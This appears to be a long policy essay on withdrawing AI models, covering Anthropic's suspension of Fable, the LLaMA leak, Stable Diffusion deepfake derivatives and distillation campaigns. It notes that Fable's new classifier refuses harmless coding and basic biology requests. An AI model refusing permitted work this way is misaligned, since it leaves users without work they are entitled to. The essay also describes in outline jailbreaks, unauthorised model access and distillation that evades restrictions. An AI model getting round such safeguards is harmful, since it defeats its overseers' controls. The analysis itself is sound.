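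Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to the less capable Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Customers got back a more restricted product than the one they had lost, because the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions as well.

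Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, assign staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he lifted the controls because Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks. These promises may have mattered more than the new classifier. According to Anthropic, government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

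Car recalls start from a legal definition of a safety defect, but AI companies and governments have no agreed test for when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has proposed a test with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The test would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. Based on Anthropic's test results, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. A common scale would make withdrawal decisions more predictable, although companies and officials could still disagree about the scores.

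### What a shutdown cannot reach

Disabling a model stops it from answering new requests but leaves everyone with the answers they already have. Fable was available for three days, and anyone who had used it to find a flaw in somebody else's software still knew about the flaw on 13 June. Any code it had written still ran. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a user posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it supplied them. The rollback of GPT-4o stopped that version of the model from giving such answers, but it came too late for anyone who had already acted on one.

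People also keep what they have learned about a model's weaknesses. While Fable was offline, Amazon's researchers still knew how to get around its safeguards, as did anyone else who had found the method. Anthropic could make that knowledge less useful by training a classifier against the method before Fable returned, because every user of a hosted model has to go through the latest safeguards. But someone who has learned how to attack a bank's software can use that knowledge until the bank fixes the flaw.

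Shutting down a hosted model does not affect models that other developers have distilled from its outputs. A three-day window limits how many outputs anyone can collect, but GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for most of two years.

A company that hosts a model has records of its use. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable, so on 12 June it could in principle have searched every conversation since the launch for dangerous answers, closed the accounts involved and warned the likely targets, but it could not have taken back the answers. Carmakers similarly trace owners through registration files, while the publisher of an open-weight model has no comparable records.

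Users can also reach the same hosted weights by several routes. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advised companies to check whether any of their suppliers could still send requests to a suspended model. The original developer can close all these routes only if it and its partners hold every copy of the weights. A stolen copy would have kept working throughout the 19-day suspension.

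### The costs of an easy recall

The owner of a recalled car can usually keep driving it until it is repaired, but Fable's customers lost the whole product on a Friday evening without notice. Some had built it into internal tools, sales systems or software that ran without supervision. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that these companies could face interruptions even if all their staff were American, and that some might not know they depended on Fable, because their systems adopted the newest model automatically. Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which stayed online, but they might first have to check the replacement against their contracts, validation procedures and industry rules.

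Easy reversal may also affect what developers release. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) mathematically models a firm choosing between a cheap, easily reversed patch and a more expensive change that is harder to undo, such as a new base model. In the model's solution, the firm patches often and makes larger changes rarely. This result is theoretical, but OpenAI's conduct is consistent with it. The company made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. It released the flattering one even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, because automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. A company that knows it can roll back an update next week has less reason to spend another week testing it, which leaves its users to find the faults.

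Whoever can change or withdraw a hosted model also has considerable power over everyone else. OpenAI changed how ChatGPT spoke to hundreds of millions of people without announcing it, and later admitted that this was a mistake. People who preferred GPT-4o could complain, which worked in August 2025, but they could not keep a copy. The government has similar power over Anthropic. Bove describes a continuing risk that officials could turn off the company's models whenever they see fit, at a time when Anthropic was preparing to go public. The government and Anthropic had already clashed that year over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When officials do not publish their reasons, outsiders cannot tell a safety measure from pressure on a company that has annoyed them.

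Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. That would reduce the risk of arbitrary shutdowns, but a slower procedure would also make hosted recalls less useful in an emergency.

Customers and foreign governments can also protect themselves by using models that Washington cannot switch off. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that the suspension gave other countries a strong incentive to develop their own frontier models or turn to less restrictive suppliers. A company that downloads an open-weight model gets the same protection. If that model later proves dangerous, no developer or government can disable it as quickly as Anthropic disabled Fable.

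## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and takedown notices against copied weights

In March 2023, someone published the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA without permission. Meta sent takedown notices, and the platforms that received them complied, but the model was still easy to find and download elsewhere.

### From approved researchers to 4chan

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced the model on 24 February in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Meta gave the weights only to applicants it approved case by case, mostly researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. They had to accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta meant these conditions to prevent misuse, but every approved applicant received the complete files, so the conditions worked only if none of them shared the files.

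On 3 March a BitTorrent link to the weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, found that the leaked files matched Meta's official ones. Meta did not deny the leak and said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that several torrents were soon circulating and that one user proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page for LLaMA.

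Meta sent its first takedown requests on 6 March, to Hugging Face, where users had uploaded the weights. Hugging Face removed the copies, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users not to upload any more.

Meta (2023) next sent GitHub a notice, dated 20 March, through an agent, OpSec Online. It complained about a single repository (a project's folder of files) called llama-dl, and alleged that all or most of its forks, the copies other GitHub users had made, infringed Meta's rights to the same extent. Because the repository and its forks numbered more than 100, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 of them.

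GitHub could do this because it records which repositories are forks of which, but nobody has such records for copies elsewhere. The llama-dl repository contained a script that downloaded LLaMA from another server, not the weights themselves. Removing it took away a convenient way to get the model, but did not affect that server, the torrents or the files people had already saved. Anyone who had kept the script could keep using it as long as the server stayed up.

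Meta sent its first takedown requests three days after the leak and its GitHub notice after 17 days. This was quick compared with a product recall, where an American carmaker has 60 days to write to owners. But anyone who had finished downloading the files could already share them with others.

Copyright was also an uncertain basis for the notices. Courts may decide that it does not protect weights, which a computer calculates from text that mostly belongs to other people. Meta was in an awkward position too, since Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* summarises a Business Insider report that the company used copyright to protect Llama while arguing against other people's copyright claims. Takedowns can also be temporary. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Restores Repo of GTA Mod 'Multi Theft Auto'* describes a case outside AI in which GitHub restored a game mod after the company that complained did not sue.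 Even if Meta had won completely in court, it would still not have known where the copies of LLaMA were.

### How BitTorrent keeps a file available

An ordinary download comes from a server, and it stops working when the server's owner deletes the file. With BitTorrent, the people who want a file supply it to one another. The first person to share it runs a program that cuts the file into pieces and calculates a hash for each, which is a short string of characters that changes if the data changes even slightly. The program lists these hashes with the names and sizes of the files, then computes one more hash from the list to identify the whole collection. A magnet link contains that last hash in a single line of text, short enough to post on a message board.

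Someone who opens the link has to find other users with the file. A server called a tracker can supply their addresses, but most BitTorrent programs can also use a distributed hash table, which is a directory spread across the users' computers. Closing the tracker therefore does not necessarily stop the sharing. By 2013, the largest of these directories had between 16 million and 28 million users at any one time.

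A BitTorrent program fetches different pieces of a file from different people and starts passing them on before its own download is complete. It checks each piece against its hash and discards any that are damaged or doctored, so users do not have to trust one another. One complete copy is enough to supply everybody else. If no complete copy is left, users can still reassemble the file as long as each piece survives on somebody's machine.

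Companies can ask websites to remove links and can see the IP addresses of people currently sharing a file, but they cannot see a copy on a disconnected disk.

### 100,000 airbags and 100,000 files

Suppose 100,000 cars have equally dangerous airbags and the manufacturer replaces the airbags in all but 100. The total risk falls by 99.9 per cent and stays that low, because an unrepaired car cannot make the others defective again.

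Now suppose that 100,000 people have a copy of a dangerous file and the authorities delete 99.9 per cent of the copies. A hundred are again left, but any one of their holders can restore the rest. If the number of copies doubles at regular intervals, the recovery takes:

doublings = log₂(1 ÷ share of copies left)

If takedown notices leave one copy in a thousand, the number of copies returns to its earlier level after log₂(1,000), or about ten, doublings. For example, if 100,000 copies are reduced to 100 and the number then doubles every day, there are about 100,000 again after ten days.

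| Share removed | Airbags or copies left | Airbag risk left | Doublings until 100,000 copies exist again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | 10% | 3.3 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 1% | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| 99.999% | 1 | 0.001% | 16.6 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | Never |

Each time the authorities delete nine tenths of the remaining copies, the number of copies must double another 3.3 times to recover, whether it fell from 100,000 to 10,000 or from 100 to ten. The removal becomes permanent only when they delete the last copy, and they would not know that they had done so, because nobody knows how many copies there were to begin with.

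Real copies would not multiply so regularly. Their number grows only if holders share the file and other people want it, so a model that is no longer popular may never regain its earlier number of copies. A mass deletion would also leave far fewer people able to use the model for a while, which could matter a great deal if defenders needed only a few more weeks to prepare. But the remaining holders would include people who ignored a takedown notice, and they are probably more likely than others to misuse the file or pass it on.

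### What removal from the main platforms can achieve

Deleting a model from the main platforms stops many casual misusers, because they take the easiest route. In 2023, people who downloaded LLaMA still needed technical skill to set it up, and Meta had not trained it to hold a conversation. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version.

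That obstacle shrank quickly. At two bytes per parameter, the 65-billion-parameter version needs about 130 gigabytes of memory, more than the 80 gigabytes on the largest version of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chip. Yet *Runaway LLaMA* reports that one user soon ran it on a single A100, which rented for a few dollars an hour. Storing each parameter in four bits rather than sixteen makes this possible by cutting the requirement to about 33 gigabytes. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook. On 10 March, ten days before the notice to GitHub, Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running the model on ordinary computers.

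Hardware is a more serious limit for larger models. The biggest version of Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. Few individuals own a machine with that much memory, and anyone who rents one depends on a cloud company that can refuse to run the model. But these limits give little protection against a government or a well-funded criminal group.

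Takedowns also have the most effect on people who were likely to behave well anyway. Stanford University researchers withheld the weights of Alpaca, their fine-tuned version of LLaMA, while they consulted Meta, but 4chan users shared LLaMA's weights without permission. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", because most of the public still had no easy access but any malicious person who looked for it could get it. Compliance can still reduce supply years later. The Heretic project deleted its Llama derivatives after a legal notice on Meta's behalf, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta Inc*.

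Removing one model achieves less when the same platform offers many like it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July 2026 the platform had hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed, and many were still there in November.

### Rare files and the LibreAGI archive

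An obscure model can disappear if its author deletes it and nobody else has saved a copy. LibreAGI, a private BitTorrent site, tries to prevent this by having its members store copies of open models. Members earn credits for keeping a file available to others, at four times the basic rate if theirs is the only copy.

In *LibreAGI*, Park (2026) examined the site's public catalogue as of 30 November. Of its 33 entries, 30 were from the Qwen family of models, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops. In 23 of the 33, someone had removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Park compared every entry with its original on Hugging Face and found that the file sizes and hashes matched.

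The catalogue also contains the list of hashes for each torrent. If LibreAGI closes, anyone can use these lists to set up a new tracker, and members who still have the files can keep sharing them under the same hashes. Shutting down the site would therefore not delete members' copies and would make them harder to find only briefly. The collection is also cheap to keep, since all 33 entries total about 936 gigabytes and fit on a single one-terabyte disk.

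LibreAGI's catalogue is tiny compared with the thousands of similar models on Hugging Face. It had not yet saved any files from deletion, because all 30 of the repositories they came from were still online on 1 December. The public catalogue does not show how many members hold each file, so some entries may depend on one person's computer, and Park could not check whether members were sharing the files. The site appears to be new, since the Internet Archive first recorded it on 1 November 2026. It accepts only models with certain open licences, which would exclude the leaked LLaMA files. LibreAGI shows that some people want to preserve open models and have a plausible way to do it, but not yet that a model, especially one few people want, will survive there after its host deletes it.

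### Meta's own open releases

The American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta about the leak on 6 June 2023. Their letter, published by Hawley's office in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), accused the company of releasing LLaMA without a meaningful assessment of the risks. They warned that open models, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". They also asked what takedown notices Meta had sent, and whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API instead. API access would have let Meta keep the weights, but it would have ruled out some kinds of research.

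The senators had few examples of serious harm. They mentioned that people had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and that it would write a fraudulent request for money when ChatGPT refused. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish had predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that people had long predicted malicious use of language models but that there seemed to be no documented cases. Many cases could have gone unnoticed, since recipients cannot tell from a fraudulent email which model wrote it. The leak shows that a company cannot get its weights back, but LLaMA was weak by later standards, so the leak is poor evidence of how much damage a more dangerous model could do.

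Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July, Meta (2023) itself released the weights of a newer model, Llama 2. They were free for research and commercial use, though a policy prohibited certain uses. The company argued that openness was safer because outside researchers could find problems and help to fix them. It had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA. The leak may have influenced the decision, but Meta also had commercial reasons. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's success. After the release, suppressing the leaked files had much less point, because anyone could legally download a better model.

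Meta released the weights of Llama 3 in 2024 and of the first Llama 4 models in April 2025. A year later it replaced Llama in its own chatbots with a new model, Muse Spark. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta announced a renewed focus on open weights and released a new model, Muse Glimmer. It also reports that Meta promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2.

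### Unauthorised access to Mythos

News reports also used the word "leak" in April 2026, when unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that a handful of people in a private chat group gained access on the day the model was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online address from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. They reportedly used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

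These people could send requests to Mythos, but none of the reports suggests that they had its weights. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* quotes a company spokesperson who said the breach was contained within a contractor's systems and did not affect Anthropic's own. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* adds that the investigation was still open and the full scope of the access was unclear.

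Because Anthropic hosts the model, it can end this kind of access and choose who keeps it. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) found that after the American export-control order in June, some early testers, including the companies Dragos and Cisco, could still use the preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had lost access. Meta could not have cut off even the researchers it had approved, because they had the files.

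However, closing access depends on noticing the intruder. David Lindner of the security company Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos, which made unauthorised use nearly inevitable. He also thought that if a random chat group could get in, China must already have done so, but he gave no evidence.

A secret theft of weights would be harder to deal with than either incident. The LLaMA leak became known because somebody posted a link. A government or criminal group that stole a leading model's weights would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not notice the theft or might choose not to disclose it. The lack of a public announcement is therefore weak evidence that a model's weights have not been stolen.

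## Altered versions of Stable Diffusion

Takedown notices like Meta's work even less well against derivatives, because a search for the original file misses them. The best-documented case is Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The companies Runway and Stability AI developed it with a university group, CompVis, and its weights became public in August 2022. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites a count of more than 100,000 fine-tuned variants on one website, Civitai. Most variants are unrelated to abuse, but some people adapted the model to make sexual images of real people or of children, which led to attempts to withdraw the training data, the model and its derivatives.

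### How people make derivatives

A full fine-tune can change all of a model's weights and produces a new file about as large as the old one. Version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion was itself made this way. Its developers trained version 1.2, which continued the training of version 1.1, for another 595,000 steps, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) costs less and leaves the original weights alone. The weights in one part of a model form a table of numbers, W. LoRA learns a correction to that table and stores it as two much narrower tables, A and B:

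adapted weights = W + B × A

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. B might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A might have 8 rows and 1,000 columns, for a total of 16,000 numbers. Multiplying B by A gives a correction for every number in W. People share only A and B, as a small add-on file that users load on top of the original model.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them number by number, so the result has more than one parent model. Compressing a model changes its file's hash but barely changes the pictures it makes. Hugging Face's archive page *Stable Diffusion v1.5* links to both an exact copy of version 1.5 and a compressed 16-bit one.

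People can easily lose track of which models and add-ons derive from Stable Diffusion. The maker of a derivative can name it without mentioning Stable Diffusion and generally has no duty to tell the original developer about it. An add-on file contains none of the original's weights, but it needs a base model to work. Deleting every copy of Stable Diffusion would therefore disable some add-ons, but others would still work with a compatible fine-tune or merge.

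### Cleaning the LAION-5B dataset

Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion links to web images and their captions, which the German non-profit LAION had published for anyone to use. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the dataset for child sexual abuse images. He compared the images' hashes with lists of known abuse images and used classifiers and similarity searches to find others, which outside organisations then checked. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008.

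LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the study, and released a cleaned version on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) reports using 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes abuse images, and a few thousand from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them.

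LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But the check could find only abuse images that one of these organisations had already catalogued, so the original dataset may have contained more. LAION also removed about 65 million links that its filters flagged as suspicious, which may have included links to some of the uncatalogued images.

Withdrawing the dataset could not delete the pictures that other people had already downloaded. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, such datasets are hard to clean because no central authority hosts the pictures. LAION urged everyone with the old version to switch to the new one, or to compare the two and delete whatever the new one lacked. Because this comparison could have exposed a dangerous list of links to abuse images, LAION also removed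 tens of millions of harmless links to hide the few that led to illegal material.

Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it, because editing the data does not alter their weights. Clean data also does not guarantee a safe model. *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that anti-abuse researchers had previously thought image models could produce abusive images of children without any in their training data. Stanford thought the abuse images in LAION-5B had probably made the problem worse.

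### Runway's removal of version 1.5

Stability AI filtered the training data for later versions of Stable Diffusion, which made harmful images much harder to produce, but this worked only for people willing to switch. Thiel's study described an older version as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and Thiel wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering it. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told O'Brien and Hadero that "we can't take that back" because many people already had the model on their own machines.

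Runway removed version 1.5 from its Hugging Face page on 29 August 2024, eight months after the study. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the company called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway a few days earlier why the model was still available, so criticism may have influenced the timing.

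IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that the model was downloaded from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the month before its removal, although the number of people who downloaded it was probably much smaller, because software can fetch a model automatically. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down itself. Civitai kept offering version 1.5 and hundreds of its derivatives, and said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

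By 7 September, nine days after the removal, a community account had put version 1.5 back on Hugging Face. Hugging Face showed 3.77 million monthly downloads on the account's page, *SD v1.5*, in April 2025 and 2.36 million that November. Both are well below 6 million. The removal may have caused some of the fall, but by then people also had better image models to choose from.

Existing derivatives needed hardly any changes. The example code for Hyper-SD, an add-on from the Chinese company ByteDance, referred to Runway's page. *Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated* (CaioXapelaum, 2024) proposed replacing two lines of that code.

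It was not even clear who should recall version 1.5. Runway had published it, and Stability AI had paid for the computing power to train it but says it neither released nor maintained it. In *Report : Legal issue(s)*, a thread about an earlier takedown request, Hugging Face marked Runway's page as having disputed rights and asked both companies to explain themselves publicly.

### Counting deepfake models

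Hawkins and colleagues studied what they call deepfake models, which are derivatives made to produce pictures of a particular, identifiable person. The researchers generated no pictures themselves and relied on the names, tags and descriptions that uploaders had written.

As of December 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", with about 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. The tag covers derivatives of every base model, so not all of these came from Stable Diffusion. Four in five of the tagged models were LoRA add-ons. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

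A few users uploaded a large share of the models. On Civitai, 2,804 users had uploaded at least one model, and one of them had uploaded 975. About half had uploaded only one each, which together made up 4 per cent of the total. Banning the most active uploaders would therefore remove many models from the site quickly.

Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for image models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. Flux is a newer family of open image models from Black Forest Labs. After discarding rarely used models and plain or compressed copies of the originals, they labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. They classed 810 of the 10,991 Stable Diffusion models (about 7 per cent) and 1,271 of the 4,358 Flux models (29 per cent) as deepfake models. Of these 2,081 deepfake models, 96 per cent depicted women. The researchers found no sign that any of the people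 depicted had consented.

These numbers are probably too low, because the search missed derivatives that were shared privately or whose names do not mention their parent. Not every deepfake model is for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models as "sexy", and far fewer as explicit. The tags may understate how many were for sexual images, since Civitai prohibited such images of real people and uploaders therefore had a reason to avoid those tags.

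Flux came out in August 2024, the same month Runway removed version 1.5. By December, 44 per cent of the Flux add-ons the researchers examined on Civitai were deepfake models. People had downloaded Flux deepfake models from the site about 722,000 times, compared with 759,000 for those based on Stable Diffusion, which had been available two years longer. Even if Runway had erased version 1.5 and everything made from it, people could still have made deepfakes with Flux.

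### Tracing a model's parents

Car parts also pass through several companies before they reach the public. Takata's inflators ended up in many brands of car, but suppliers and carmakers recorded which parts went into which cars, so they could list the vehicles affected by a faulty inflator. Nobody has a list like this for Stable Diffusion. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that open models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in different countries, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable for harm.

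Some of the information platforms do record is wrong. The archive page for version 1.5 lists version 1.4 as its parent, but the model card shows that both versions descend from 1.2. Hugging Face also lists models last updated in October 2023 as trained on LAION's cleaned dataset, which did not exist until August 2024. Anyone who relied on that list would wrongly conclude that these models had never been exposed to the original data.

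Platforms could also compare the files themselves. In 2023 Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn, an organisation that works against child sexual abuse, suggested that companies share hashes of abusive models, as they already do for abuse images. She told O'Brien and Hadero that nobody was doing this yet. Shared hashes would block only unaltered copies of those models.

Other methods detect similarities that survive alteration. A lightly fine-tuned model's weights are usually much closer to its parent's than to an unrelated model's, and a merge may resemble both of its parents. A developer can also hide a recognisable pattern, called a watermark, in the weights. This has to be done before release, so it doesn't help with copies people already have.

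It is unclear how accurate such methods would be against someone trying to evade them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* gives no error rates. The institute says people can get around the methods with some effort, and calls for work to benchmark and refine them. It still expects them to be useful, as fingerprints are in criminal investigations, and thinks the main obstacle is getting distribution platforms to adopt them. Even an accurate test could be used only on files that investigators can find, and it would not show which of the many altered versions of Stable Diffusion are harmful.

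### Bans, payments and criminal law

Platforms can block or remove abusive derivatives without knowing which models they were built from. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images and was removing between five and ten such models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed to produce photorealistic pictures of minors, which suggests that Civitai's enforcement worked, at least for openly labelled models.

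The rules on images of adults were weaker or less strictly enforced. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people, but the ban covered pictures on its site, not what a downloaded model could produce. An uploader could comply by choosing innocent sample pictures. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown, yet the researchers found almost 200 deepfake models there.

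Companies that supply services to a platform can also force changes. Civitai let visitors generate pictures on its website using computing power from OctoML. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes how both companies tightened their controls after the outlet investigated abusive requests. OctoML's new filter blocked a request for nudity in 404 Media's test, but it covered only pictures made through the hosted service.

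Payment companies have similar power over websites that depend on card payments. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2024 that customers could pay by credit card for services that make fake nudes from photographs of clothed people, and urged technology companies to work with payment providers to cut off those services. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models of real people. This closed the largest public source of such models in the study by Hawkins and colleagues.

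In principle, criminal law can also reach people who have already downloaded an abusive model. Police who find an illegal model on a suspect's computer can seize the machine, even if it has never been connected to a file-sharing network. According to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), relaying a report in The Guardian, British law now bans both adapting an AI model to create child abuse images and distributing such a model. Developing a model for hyper-realistic abuse images can lead to five years in prison.

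Britain also has new offences for tools that make fake intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), guidance for police from 15 October, covers both making and supplying these tools. The law has changed considerably since early 2025, when Hawkins and colleagues noted that Britain prohibited spreading deepfakes but not generating them.

These laws target tools built or adapted for abuse, so they probably do not make it illegal to own the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has many lawful uses. The police also have to find the people who have an illegal model, some of whom live abroad. Britain is therefore putting more pressure on sites that host the images, whichever model produced them. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) announced in November that platforms must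 remove users as soon as they share child abuse images.

The available figures do not show a fall in abuse. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated child abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. At that rate, the 2026 total would be nearly three times that of 2025. Girls appeared in 98 per cent of the images for which the IWF had recorded age and gender. *Rapid rise in AI-generated child abuse content, warns watchdog* (Milmo, 2026) reports that campaigners warned regulation was struggling to keep up.

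The IWF can count only what it finds, so better detection could account for some of the increase. The figures also exclude videos, which are becoming more common, and do not show how many images came from Stable Diffusion's derivatives. Casper and colleagues describe altered open image models as the most common tools for making synthetic abuse images. Bans and prosecutions may have prevented a larger increase, but the totals are not enough to tell. Reports from victims have also increased. According to InternetUA, children have made 420 reports about apparently faked or altered explicit images of themselves so far in 2026, already more than the 397 in all of 2025.

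## Capabilities that spread without the weights

If every copy of a model disappeared, other developers could still build one with the same abilities. They could train it on answers they had saved from the old model, use methods the original developer had published, or find their own. Training a model to a given level also gets cheaper every year, so more developers can afford to try.

### How distillation works

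In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a more capable "teacher". The student's developer collects a large set of prompts, such as programming problems, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning, because a worked solution shows the student how to approach similar problems. The developer then discards wrong or badly written answers and trains the student on the rest.

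Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in a saved answer, the student calculates how probable that token is, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total of these penalties:

penalty for one token = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

The penalty is 2.3 if the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.1, and 0.22 if that probability was 0.8. Training on many millions of tokens makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written. The student can be smaller and cheaper to run than its teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique legitimate and widely used, since AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones for customers.

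A student does not automatically acquire the teacher's safeguards along with its abilities. It could learn to refuse dangerous requests if the saved answers included refusals, but its developer can leave those out. The classifiers that monitor a hosted model's conversations are separate programs, so the student does not acquire them. Blocking dangerous topics doesn't fully solve the problem. In experiments described in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic found that distillation can help a student gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the saved exchanges contain little about those subjects. The student picks up general reasoning, which it can apply to almost any task.

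### The September 2026 advisory

American companies and officials made increasingly detailed accusations of unauthorised distillation during 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, sent federal agencies a memo with similar accusations.

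The most detailed government account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory of 8 September from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies accuse six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens through millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say the Chinese government has probably been aware of this. The companies allegedly broke the American developers' terms of use and got around their regional restrictions, partly by using resellers.

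The agencies do not give a total for each company. Anthropic published counts of the exchanges it had observed with its own models in 2026:

| Company | Period | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
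| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because the periods differ. DeepSeek's total is about half Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high, perhaps because Anthropic chose two busy weeks. Anthropic also accused MiniMax and a seventh company, SenseTime, but gave no totals for them.

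Closing a user's account does not recover the answers the user has already collected, and people trade transcripts of them. SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, and some resellers save their customers' conversations without permission to sell them. The developer of a hosted model keeps its weights but may know no more about where its transcripts are than Meta knew about where copies of LLaMA were.

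### How much ability came from American models

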